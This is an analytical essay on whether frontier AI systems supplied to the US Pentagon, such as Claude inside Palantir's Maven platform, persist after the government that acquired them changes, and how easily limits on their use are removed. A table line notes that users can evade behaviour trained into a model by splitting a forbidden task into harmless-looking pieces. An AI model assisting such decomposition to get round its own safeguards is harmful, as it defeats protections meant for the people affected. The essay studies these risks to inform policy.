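# AI Capabilities That Outlast the Democratic Government That Received Them

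## The argument and the terms it uses

AI developers are the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. They supply these models to governments, directly or through contractors, often with the data systems that make a model useful to an army or an intelligence service. When critics ask whether a government should have such tools, a common answer is that it is a democracy. One objection is that democracies change governments every few years while the systems stay in place, so a developer that sells to one government is in practice also selling to its successors, whoever they are.

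The US Department of War (the Pentagon) is one example. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the department was using the company's model, Claude, for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations by February 2026. He added that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks, which are not connected to the public internet. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* put the Pentagon contract at up to $200 million. President Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the next president will then take over the department with whatever models it is running, the records connected to them and the staff who know how to use them. Nobody will ask the developer to approve the new customer. The model may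 no longer be Claude, but the change of supplier will matter little to the next president. Amodei's statement came out of a dispute over contract terms, and in it he offered to help move the work to another supplier if the Pentagon dropped Anthropic.

### The case for arming democracies

Amodei had made the general case a month earlier in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). His main political fear is that autocracies will use very powerful AI to repress their own people beyond any hope of revolt, and to overpower other countries. He argues that democracies need comparably powerful AI because nothing else could hold autocracies off. He gives this as his reason for supplying the defence and intelligence agencies of the United States and its democratic allies.

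Amodei ranks democracies second among the actors he worries about, behind the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of non-democratic countries with large data centres and AI companies. Democracies have safeguards that stop armies and spies from turning on the population, but a government might get round these safeguards with AI tools because the tools need so few operators. He says some of the safeguards are already eroding. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it. He therefore argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

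He treats domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as wholly illegitimate under that rule. He is less strict about fully autonomous weapons and AI for strategic decisions because he thinks democracies may need them, but he wants close scrutiny and enough "fingers on the button" that a handful of people could not run a drone army alone. He also wants new civil liberties legislation and possibly a constitutional amendment.

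The limits in Anthropic's contracts were a little different. In his statement, Amodei lists two excluded uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and does not mention propaganda. His objection to autonomous weapons is largely practical. He says that today's models are too unreliable and that proper oversight does not yet exist, but that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence later. By his account, then, this limit could lapse as the technology improves.

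Anthropic has a commercial interest here, and Kahn reads the essay as partly a marketing message, though not an insincere one. The Decoder argues more sharply that a company arming democracy against foreign autocrats could end up strengthening autocracy at home, since Anthropic reaches classified networks partly through the contractor Palantir, whose software US immigration authorities use to track down migrants.

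### The argument in five premises

The reply to Amodei accepts most of what he says about the danger. It differs over the date at which a developer should judge its client. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. The capability persists after the government that acquired it has gone or changed character.
2. Control of the capability passes with the office.
3. A successor government can remove the limits on use that its predecessor accepted.
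4. Some of the possible successors would abuse the capability.
5. Once such a successor has it, perhaps nobody can take it back.

The conclusion is that the client is the state over the whole life of the system, and that a developer should judge the sale by every government likely to control it in that time.

*Capability* here means everything a government can do with an AI system, and it includes the model, the data, the connected software and the trained staff. These parts age differently. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. A data pipeline, the software that continually collects records from many sources, links them and feeds them to analysts or models, needs upkeep. To show that a capability would persist, one therefore has to know who holds the weights, who maintains the pipelines and how long the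 system would stay usable if the developer stopped supporting it. A fair objection is that old models fall behind quickly. A capability that still runs in ten years may give little advantage over a rival state, though it might still give a considerable one over citizens with no comparable AI of their own.

The claim that control of AI capabilities passes with the office is mostly a matter of constitutional law, and hardly anyone would dispute it for an ordinary handover. The useful evidence is about irregular handovers, and whether a junta or an occupying army gets working systems or computers it cannot unlock.

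The claim about limits needs more care, because *limit on use* covers things as different as a rule, a contract term, an oversight body, a human refusal and a behaviour trained into the model. For each one, the useful evidence is who can undo it and how many people have to agree. A president can replace an executive order alone but needs the legislature to replace a statute. A sunset clause ends a law, licence or programme on a set date unless somebody renews it, so whoever wants to continue has to act. Limits can also weaken without anyone deciding to remove them, through function creep, the use of a system or dataset for purposes other than its original one. Amodei's interest in a constitutional amendment makes sense in this light, because an amendment is about the hardest limit for a later president to remove.

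The premise about dangerous successors requires two kinds of evidence, neither of which a frightening scenario provides. The first is how often democracies like the client turn into something worse within the working life of a system. The second is what past governments that inherited such systems did with them.

*Clawback* means taking a capability away from a government that already has it. A developer, court, legislature or later government might try it, and the record of such attempts is the evidence that matters. The argument depends heavily on clawback being unreliable. If it were reliable, a developer could sell a capability now and withdraw it at the first sign of trouble, and the argument would amount only to advice to monitor the government's use of it.

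The bad outcome needs all five premises to hold, so doubts about them add up. If each had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be 0.8^5, or about 33%. The joint probability would be higher than that because the premises are not independent. The successor most inclined to abuse a system is also the one most inclined to remove its limits and defy a court that orders it to stop.

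The argument also assumes, without stating it, that a supplier is morally responsible for foreseeable use by people it never dealt with. Amodei uses somewhat similar reasoning when he urges caution about building very large data centres abroad in countries with weak legal protections, because the governments there could later seize them. The five premises extend this reasoning to democracies.

A developer that accepts this conclusion has to assess the governments that may later inherit the capability, as well as the one buying it. It could still sell, because it thinks an undefended democracy is the worse risk, or it could sell a narrower capability.

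### How control changes character

A *successor government* is whoever controls the state's systems after the government that acquired them. The argument requires the term to also cover the same leaders once they have thrown off constraints.

In an ordinary alternation of power, one party loses an election and another takes office. The new government inherits its predecessor's staff, budgets and access intact. The courts, the legislature and the press also remain in place, so the new government is subject to the same checks.

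Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, courts, press or other checks by an elected government. The contract has the same signatory throughout, so nothing naturally prompts the developer to reassess its client. The developer can keep saying that it supplies a democracy, and be formally correct, long after that description has stopped being reassuring.

A coup or a conquest immediately ends the legal limits on an AI capability. It may also disable the capability, since staff can flee or refuse to work and outside suppliers can cut off service, though AI might help a coup succeed. Conquest further complicates the argument because a democracy without AI may be more likely to lose a war, and the winner then controls everything the state owned. Amodei argues for arming democracies partly to prevent this kind of succession, so refusing to supply them carries its own succession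 risk.

Persistence is a weaker claim than lock-in or irreversibility. *Persistence* means only that the capability stays usable. *Lock-in* is a state of affairs that keeps itself in place, here because the capability helps its holder stay in power. A transfer is *irreversible* if nobody can undo it, whatever the reason. For example, a government might hold a copy of model weights that no one can recall, use it to translate foreign newspapers, and still lose the next election. The capability would be persistent and its transfer irreversible, but there would be no lock-in. A regime might also depend for its survival on a surveillance service that a foreign company hosts and could switch off at any time. This would be lock-in that an outsider could end. The five premises include persistence and the possibility of irreversibility. They do not depend on lock-in, though it would make them much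 more alarming, since the abusive successor would then stay in power for a long time.

### Church, Binney and Snowden

The worry is older than AI, and its best-known versions all concern the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service. In January 1975 the Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate the intelligence agencies, and Senator Frank Church of Idaho led the committee that did so. According to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight*, the committee found that telecommunications companies had been giving the NSA copies of all telegrams entering and leaving the country, and that the agency had monitored people on a watch list that included Church and two other committee members.

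On 17 August 1975, Church said on NBC's *Meet the Press* that a capability built to watch foreign enemies could at any time be turned on the American people. If a dictator ever took over, he warned, it could enable the government "to impose total tyranny", a remark Bamford later quoted in *NSA, the Agency That Could Be Big Brother*. Church described the result as "the abyss from which there is no return". His warning contains most of the five premises: the capability exists, a later ruler gets it, that ruler uses it against the country's own people, and nobody can undo the result.

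Church's remedy, which is less often remembered, was to make the NSA operate within the law and under proper supervision. He did not ask Congress to dismantle its equipment. The reforms that followed likewise limited how agencies could use their capabilities. The Levin Center names permanent intelligence committees in both houses of Congress and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which required agencies to get a special court's permission before surveilling American citizens. Church knew that such limits vary in strength, and he criticised President Ford's order against political assassinations because any later president could set it aside with another order. Bamford was writing during a scandal over a president who had secretly told the NSA to bypass the special court.

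In 2012 William Binney, a former NSA official, spoke to the journalist James Bamford for an article in *Wired* about a $2 billion data centre that the agency was building in Utah. Binney held his thumb and forefinger close together and said the country was "that far from a turnkey totalitarian state", a line that EFF (2012) reprinted. A turnkey plant is one that the builder hands over ready to run. According to The Blaze (2012), Binney had earlier proposed an automated system for obtaining warrants, and had hoped that the Obama administration would bring reform. The surveillance system instead continued without that reform, even under a successor from whom he had expected restraint.

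Edward Snowden came closest to the full argument. In June 2013 Greenwald, MacAskill and Poitras (2013), in *Edward Snowden*, named the 29-year-old employee of an NSA contractor as the source of the leaks about NSA surveillance. In the interview, which Rap Genius' *Interview On NSA Whistleblowing (Full Transcript)* gives in full, Snowden says that only policy restrains the surveillance state. He predicts that a new leader will win an election, point to some crisis and "flip the switch", that the public will have no means of opposing it, and that the result will be "turnkey tyranny". Snowden's leader is elected, whereas Church had imagined a dictator. Snowden also points out that officials can use stored data to go back through a person's past decisions and friendships, so the next government can use records gathered under this one's rules for its own purposes.

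These warnings are limited evidence. Three people with close knowledge of the NSA thought its capability could pass to a tyrant, which gives some support to the first three premises. But they offer only conviction, not data, about how likely a tyrant is. Snowden's claim that policy is the only restraint is also too strong, since the 1978 Act is a statute. The presidency has changed hands nine times since Church spoke, and elections have been held on schedule. Fifty years is a long time for no one to have used the capability to impose a tyranny. A defender of the argument can reply that the limits held well enough, or that the capability was never as ready to use as it looked, because it needed so many people to run it.

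### What AI adds

Some evidence supports that last reply. In 2005 Bamford described an NSA station in West Virginia that intercepted millions of telephone calls and e-mails an hour. The agency was also searching ethnic communities for people who could speak Dari, Urdu or Lingala and pass a security clearance. It could collect messages automatically but still needed people to understand them, and messages that nobody can understand are of little use to any government.

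Amodei expects AI to remove this bottleneck. He gives the example of a government recording every conversation held in public, which he thinks the US constitution would probably allow. No agency could have sorted through that much talk in the past, but AI could transcribe it, interpret it and piece together the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. His February statement gives a more immediate example. American agencies are already allowed to buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can automatically assemble these scattered records into a picture of any person's life, for very large numbers of people.

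People were also a restraint because they could refuse. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to object to. Analysts can refuse too. If a surveillance system needs thousands of them, a new ruler has to persuade or replace them, and any of them may leak, as Snowden did. If it needs only a few dozen, the new ruler inherits much more of what is required to run it.

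The later essay proposes corresponding limits. Courts or a legal review panel might be able to switch off autonomous weapons, Congress would ban their use at home and stop agencies from buying bulk data for domestic surveillance, and citizens facing government action would have AI as capable as the government's. Amodei also wants a coalition of democracies that share chips and AI defences, with safeguards against repression as a condition of membership. He describes how countries would join but sets no terms for recovering the chips and systems from a member that later abandons its safeguards.

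## What stays in place when a government leaves office

A coalition that wanted its AI back from such a member would first have to work out which layers of the system it was in. The model is probably the easiest layer of a government AI system to replace, though it gets most of the attention. The records and the surrounding software are harder to replace, and the government usually controls the records already.

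### Seven layers

What stays in place includes the model weights and the data pipelines. An agency may also have versions of the model customised with its own examples or instructions, and linked datasets, in which a search for one person finds that person's records from many sources. The connected software also stays, including the maps, dashboards and approval screens through which staff use the model, as do the staff and the budget lines that pay for everything.

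| Layer | Where it sits | Who can switch it off | How fast it ages | What replacing it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer's servers, a government cloud or a classified network | Whoever controls the computers | Within months, compared with newer models | Often months of security testing and integration |
| Customised versions | Beside the original model; the examples and instructions are in agency files | The agency, or whoever controls the original model | As fast as the original model, though the examples and instructions last longer | Repeating the adjustment and testing on a new model |
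| Linked datasets | Government storage, sometimes on rented machines | The agency, a court or the legislature | Addresses go stale in a few years; birth dates and past contacts do not | After deletion, often impossible at any price |
| Data pipelines | Government networks, often running a contractor's software | The agency, the contractor or the owner of a source | They can break whenever a source changes its format | Engineering work for each source |
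| Connected software | Government networks, often under a contractor's licence | The agency, or the contractor by ending support | Over years, with regular updates | For a large platform, years of work and hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Trained staff | Agencies, military units and contractors | The government by moving them, or the staff by leaving | Over a few years, as people change posts | Retraining, and slower work in the meantime |
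| Budget lines | The executive's budget and the legislature's spending laws | The legislature, or the executive by not asking for the money | Many need renewal every year | A new programme may need years to win a place |

Old records keep much of their value. A list of the people who attended a meeting in 2026 will be just as accurate in 2036, and officials may learn more from it with a better model. The list is also harder to replace than the model, because a government could look for another model but could not collect the list again if it lost its only copy.

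The pipelines that supply new records are much more fragile than the stored records. An army that seized a data centre would get the stored records, if it could unlock them, but the pipelines would start to fail once the engineers had fled. An elected successor also inherits the engineers, who can keep the pipelines running.

The layers are also much less useful apart than together. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, testified to the House Armed Services Committee that the best computer-vision models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow" in which analysts turn between eight unconnected screens. A successor who inherited only the weights would therefore have little to work with, whereas one who was missing only the weights would mainly have to find a new supplier.

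### Four forms of delivery

How long a government can keep using a model against the developer's wishes depends mostly on whose computers hold the weights.

When an agency uses a model through the developer's servers, it sends requests over the internet and receives answers, and the weights never leave the company. The developer can close the account in minutes, and may be able to see from its logs how the agency uses the model. After the account is closed, the agency still has its records, its software and everything the model produced for it.

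A developer can also run its model as a service in a government cloud, a group of data centres that meets the state's security rules and keeps government data apart from other customers' data. The developer still updates and repairs the service, so it may be able to withdraw it, depending on the contract and on who operates the machines. It is less likely to notice abuse, because security rules may keep its employees from reading what users type.

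A developer has much less control over a copy on a classified network, because it cannot access the copy from outside and somebody has to bring in and test each new version. If the developer stops cooperating, the people in charge of the machines can keep running the old copy for as long as they can maintain the hardware, even if the licence forbids it.

A government would have a stronger hold on an AI model if it owned the computers used to train it. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, said in September 2026 that the Pentagon could not use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Mazol wanted Congress to fund a programme called AI Arsenal, under which contractors would operate government-owned data centres. A model trained there on secret data would presumably be secret too, so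 the developer could hardly ask for it back.

A government can use openly downloadable weights without a supplier. Anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot recall the copies or find out who has them. Epoch AI, a research group, found in its 2025 data that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. A developer that releases weights openly cannot assess its clients, because any present or future government could use the weights. Each government would still have to supply its own data, pipelines and staff.

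### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, but the project continued and Palantir took over soon afterwards.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a platform that brings drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces together on one map. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. In the same program, a user can select a target, compare the distance, fuel and time to strike for each aircraft or weapon that could hit it, order the strike and watch the result. At Central Command, which covers the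 Middle East, the platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and it draws on many more now.

Earlier, the same work took eight or nine systems, and people moved detections from one to the next by hand. Stanley's looser count was "six, eight, ten" (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Project Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, told an interviewer that analysts had spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

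In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS puts the staffing at about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the original cell. A cell that small has far fewer people who could refuse an unlawful order, but the comparison somewhat overstates the change. The 20 people depended on others who collected the data, maintained the software and would have carried out the strikes, and those people could also refuse.

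Maven uses language models through a separate layer of Palantir software called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Staff can use it to query documents, set up assistants and build new functions without writing code. Commercial customers choose a model from a catalogue. Classified networks offer far fewer models, and until the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Claude was in practice the only choice. Palantir says that its software works with any model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, said in 2026 that relying on one vendor had been a mistake. He said he could not easily turn on a few others because connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work. The software's design therefore allows the Pentagon to replace the model, but network security slows the process.

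A Marine Corps message described Maven as government-owned and contractor-operated, with data and interfaces that belong to the department, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). A new administration would own the data from its first day but would need Palantir, or somebody equally familiar with the software, to keep the platform running, and there may be nobody else. In January 2026, the Army gave Palantir a small Maven order, worth up to $3.2 million, without competition because it believed only one company could do the work, according to HigherGov, a website that collects federal contract records.

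The main contract is much larger. It began in 2024 as a five-year award of $480 million, and an increase of up to $795 million in 2025 brought the ceiling to almost $1.3 billion, according to *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026). The work is due to finish in late May 2029 (Inside Defense, *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B*), four months after the next president takes office. The Army also has an agreement with Palantir that replaced 75 separate contracts and could be worth $10 billion over ten years, according to Jamison (2026) in *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027*. That agreement dates from August 2025, so it could still be running after the presidential elections of both 2028 and 2032.

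In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. A programme of record is a formally approved purchase with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. Feinberg wrote in a memo obtained by DefenseScoop (2026) that this status would provide "stable funding and resourcing". The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related platform, the Joint Fires Network. Congress can still refuse the money. But Maven would probably be in a later administration's next draft budget by default, and ending it would require deciding to do so and overcoming opposition.

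Maven has kept growing through two changes of party in the White House. The first Trump administration started the project. In 2022 the Biden administration divided it between the agency that analyses satellite imagery and a new digital and AI office, and in 2026 the second Trump administration ordered the whole platform moved to the digital office. In November that office became the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, 2026). Both changes of government were lawful, and each administration wanted the system, so they are weak evidence of what would happen after a coup or under a president determined to shut it down.

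Maven is also gaining users and uses. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that it now handles logistics, force readiness and budget data as well as intelligence. Mazol said it was going to the National Guard Bureau, and the Coast Guard is pursuing it too, according to Harper (2026) in *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*. The Coast Guard enforces US law at sea and is part of the Department of Homeland Security, not the Pentagon. NATO allies also use Maven, so a developer whose model runs inside it may be supplying the successors of several governments.

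### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's other large AI service, GenAI.mil, is a collection of chatbots for office work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, then added ChatGPT from OpenAI and Grok from Elon Musk's xAI in August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three had clearance for sensitive but unclassified data. The tasks are mostly routine, such as filling in travel forms and drafting policy documents.

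GenAI.mil is still widely used. Mazol said in September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel had used it and that about 500,000 did so nearly every day, as Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*. About 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI at the start of Trump's second term. In the same week as Mazol's statement, another official gave a higher figure of over 2 million users in a single week, according to Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

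GenAI.mil depends less on any one supplier than Maven does. Its users can choose among three companies' models, and an official told Vincent that the department was deliberately avoiding dependence on a single vendor. If one developer left, most users could probably switch to another model the same day. Adding a supplier takes longer. Tucker (2026) noted in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT arrived only after months of security testing.

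A service like this would lose little capability if a developer left. The Pentagon would still have the portal, the security approvals and a workforce used to working with AI. By April 2026 staff had also built 100,000 agents, small assistants that do parts of their jobs. Many of these probably consist largely of written instructions and files that another model could use after some testing.

A chatbot that fills in travel forms is of little use to a tyrant. But Mazol said the department would also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks, which hold much more sensitive records. That may narrow the difference between GenAI.mil and Maven.

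### Why leaving becomes more expensive

Economists call a process path dependent when early choices, some of them accidental, shape which choices are practical later. W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) set out an influential model in which people choose in turn between two technologies, each of which becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

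Applied to Maven, let a be the platform's usefulness on its own and b that of a rival. Let n and m be their numbers of users, and r the benefit that each additional user brings to the others. A new user prefers Maven if

a + rn > b + rm

A rival therefore has to be better by more than r(n − m). Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and, by Mazol's count, over 100,000 in September 2026. If the rival has no users and r stays the same, the advantage it needs has grown at least fivefold in 16 months. In practice r probably falls, since the hundred-thousandth user adds less than the hundredth, but the required advantage still grows. Arthur also argued that people with different tastes arrive in a random order, so a chance run of early adopters can decide which technology wins, and it may be the worse one.

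Arthur traced such effects to high set-up costs, learning, the benefits of using what others use, and people's expectations about which technology will prevail. All four apply to Maven. The Pentagon has already paid to connect and secure the data sources, and a rival would have to connect them again. Officers have learned the software. Commands that share one map can pass targets to each other without converting them, which gives other commands a reason to join. Once Feinberg had announced long-term funding, commanders had little reason to invest in an alternative.

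Paul Pierson, a political scientist, argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that these effects are often stronger in government than in markets. Poor public institutions have no competitors to drive them out, politicians care most about the next election, and the rules are often designed to make existing arrangements hard to change. A president who replaced Maven would face the disruption during the first term, and a successor might get most of the benefit. Pierson also observed that people in power can use their authority to change the rules in their own favour, which a software company's customers cannot ordinarily do.

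Arthur's model is difficult to apply to an army because it assumes that adopters decide separately and nobody can make them all move at once. A defence secretary can order every command to switch on the same day. That removes much of the coordination problem, though the military would still have to pay to retrain people and reconnect the data. Entrenched systems can also be replaced. Maven replaced eight or nine of them, but it did more than they did. Path dependence can explain why Maven itself might last, but the capability can outlast Maven if each replacement is at least as good.

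### The objection that models go out of date

The best counterargument is that AI models fall behind quickly, so a successor who takes office in three years will inherit obsolete ones.

The cost of a given level of AI performance is falling quickly, though estimates of the rate vary widely. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did equally well for 0.04 cents per question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to a thousandfold per year, depending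 on the test and the level of performance.

But o3 did not get any worse during those 18 months, even though it became a bad bargain. Two kinds of capability are easy to confuse here. *Relative capability* is what a government can do compared with its rivals, and it shrinks whenever a rival gets a better model. *Absolute capability* is whether the system can do a particular job at all, and it may be enough for use against a country's own citizens. A system that in 2026 can adequately read citizens' messages, or list everyone who attended a protest, could still do so in 2029 with the same kinds of records.

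The Pentagon's experience suggests that many government tasks do not need the newest model. The 18th Airborne Corps got its result with 20 people using the Maven of 2023 and 2024, and CSIS says the platform has improved dramatically since. Stanley, who worries about a shortage of computing power, has urged the department to choose models of the right size for each job.

Absolute capability can still decay when its targets respond. A model that breaks into phones becomes less useful as manufacturers fix the flaws it exploits, and an old system can read less as citizens move to encrypted services. Old software also accumulates security holes. Capabilities that nobody can resist after the fact, such as searching records the state already holds, should last much longer, and they are among the most important for domestic repression.

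The falling cost also makes a lost capability cheaper to regain, which is a second problem for the objection. Suppose a developer withdraws a model that cost an agency $10 million a year to run. If the cost of equal performance falls 13-fold per year, the agency could run an equivalent for about $770,000 a year after one year and about $59,000 a year after two. Roodman and Bye find that the decline slows as a performance level ages, to about 4.7-fold per year after two years. Even if the cost fell at that slower rate from the start, the agency would pay about $2.1 million a year after one year and $450,000 a year after two.

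These sums cover only running the model, and Roodman and Bye warn that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to real costs. There is no evidence in their data that security testing, integration or checking a model's work is also becoming 13 times cheaper every year. An agency that had kept its pipelines and software would get most of the benefit of cheaper models, while one starting from nothing would still face the larger bill for building them.

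The falling price of models gives developers reason to doubt that withholding one does much good, since a later government could wait and buy an equally capable model from someone else. By the same reasoning, a company that links the records and builds the platform is more responsible for what a later government can do, because its work is much harder to replace.

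## Why limits on use are removed more easily than the systems

A president could drop many of the rules on Maven's use with a signature, but ending Maven itself would be slow and expensive. Even a well-meaning new government also has more reason to revisit the limits it inherits than the systems, because it gains something from almost every system, while the limits mostly get in its way.

### Who can remove each limit

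The table ranks limits in the United States from the hardest to remove to the easiest. The last column lists ways a limit can fail while still formally in force.

| Limit | Who can remove it | How quickly | How it can fail without repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional provision | Two-thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 states | Years | Five Supreme Court justices can read it differently |
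| Statute | Both houses (usually with 60 of 100 senators) and the president | Months or years | The executive can break it in secret or interpret it narrowly |
| Staff willing to refuse | Their superiors, by dismissing or moving them | Weeks for a small team, years for an army | Staff fear punishment, or automation leaves fewer of them |
| Behaviour trained into a model | Whoever can retrain the model or choose another | Days to months | Users can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces |
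| Contract term | The agency, by renegotiating or changing supplier | Weeks to months | The supplier may be unable to see how the agency uses the model |
| Oversight body in the executive branch | The president, by dismissing its members | A day | Vacancies, secrecy or lack of money can stop its work |
| Executive order or presidential memorandum | The president | A day | Agencies may not carry it out |
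| Agency directive | The head of the agency, or the president | A day | Officials can grant waivers |

An agency directive ranks last because a cabinet secretary can cancel one without asking the president. The largest gap is between statutes and everything below them, because a president who wants to change a statute or the constitution needs the agreement of people no president can dismiss. The gaps would be smaller in some other democracies. The British Parliament can change a constitutional rule by the same simple majority as any other law, and the government usually has that majority.

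It is hard to judge how easily a government could overcome human refusal, because so much depends on how many people refuse and how much courage they have. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a 2026 set of proposals from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites the South Korean commanders who refused orders in 2024. In the United States, the Pentagon sought to punish Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, for calling on service members to resist unlawful orders. A federal judge blocked the punishment on 12 February 2026 and the government moved to appeal within two weeks, according to OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly’s punishment* (2026). A serving captain asked to run an unlawful search lacks Kelly's public platform and lawyers, and may be discouraged by the attempt to punish him even if it fails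 in court.

### The American record since January 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the main federal order on AI safety, in October 2023. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In another order soon after, he told officials to end Biden's measures to regulate advanced models (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*).

Biden's order had also called for a memorandum on AI in national security, known as NSM-25, which he signed on 24 October 2024. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* called it by far the most comprehensive statement of its kind. A companion framework banned some uses of AI by national-security agencies. They could not, for example, use AI to track people solely for exercising constitutional rights such as free speech, or remove humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons.

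Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, pointed out that Trump could rescind the memorandum on his first day, but he left it in place for more than 16 months. On 5 June 2026 he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". The framework was part of that guidance, so its prohibitions appear to have been rescinded too. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said the old memorandum had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates".

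Trump's replacement memorandum does limit how agencies use AI. They may not use it to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", and their use must respect the constitution and privacy law. But a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to the law that already forbids it, and it does not apply if government lawyers conclude that a programme is lawful. Several of Biden's prohibitions had the same weakness because they also covered only unlawful conduct. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance and, like most presidential directives, gives citizens no right to sue over a breach. EPIC, a privacy group, dismissed the memorandum's assurances on civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Michael Horowitz,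 a former Pentagon official, titled his comment in CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* "Trump's National Security Memo on AI Is All About Trust". Trump also ordered a new governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, so some of the present limits may be secret.

Inspectors general, who investigate abuse and waste from inside federal agencies, lost their independence faster than the rules changed. On the fifth day of his term, Trump dismissed 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that he had broken the law but refused to reinstate the eight who had sued (Government Executive, 2025). She noted that Trump could lawfully dismiss them again after 30 days (Spector, Reuters), so obeying the law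 would have delayed the dismissals by only about a month.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was a more specialised check. It has five seats, its members can see classified material, and it played a major part in exposing misuse of surveillance powers, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democrats. That left only Beth Williams, a Republican, on a board that needs three members to conduct oversight business.

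Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them in May 2025. He reasoned that members whom a president could dismiss at will would be "beholden to the very authority" they were meant to oversee, as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. Six weeks later an appeals court suspended his order. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), the D.C. Circuit noted that Congress had not restricted removal in the board's statute and declined to infer a restriction.

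The court then put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court had decided a similar case about Rebecca Slaughter, a trade commissioner whom Trump had dismissed in March 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Trump six to three and overturned a 91-year-old precedent, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* explains that Congress can no longer protect the members of multi-member agencies that exercise executive power from dismissal at will. It is arguable whether a board that only investigates and advises exercises such power. But PCLOB's *Events and Press* page still named only Williams as a member in November 2026, so the board had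 gone some 22 months without a quorum.

The board's staff have kept working, and in April 2026 they published a report on Section 702, the law under which agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant. The report largely praised the law and warned that the FBI might be searching the collected material for Americans too rarely. Civil liberties groups said that the report reflected the views of one member. The board does retain some independence, as its staff have also criticised the FBI, finding that its process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour. The FBI has closed an office it set up in 2020 to uncover surveillance misuse, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025).

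### The directive on autonomous weapons

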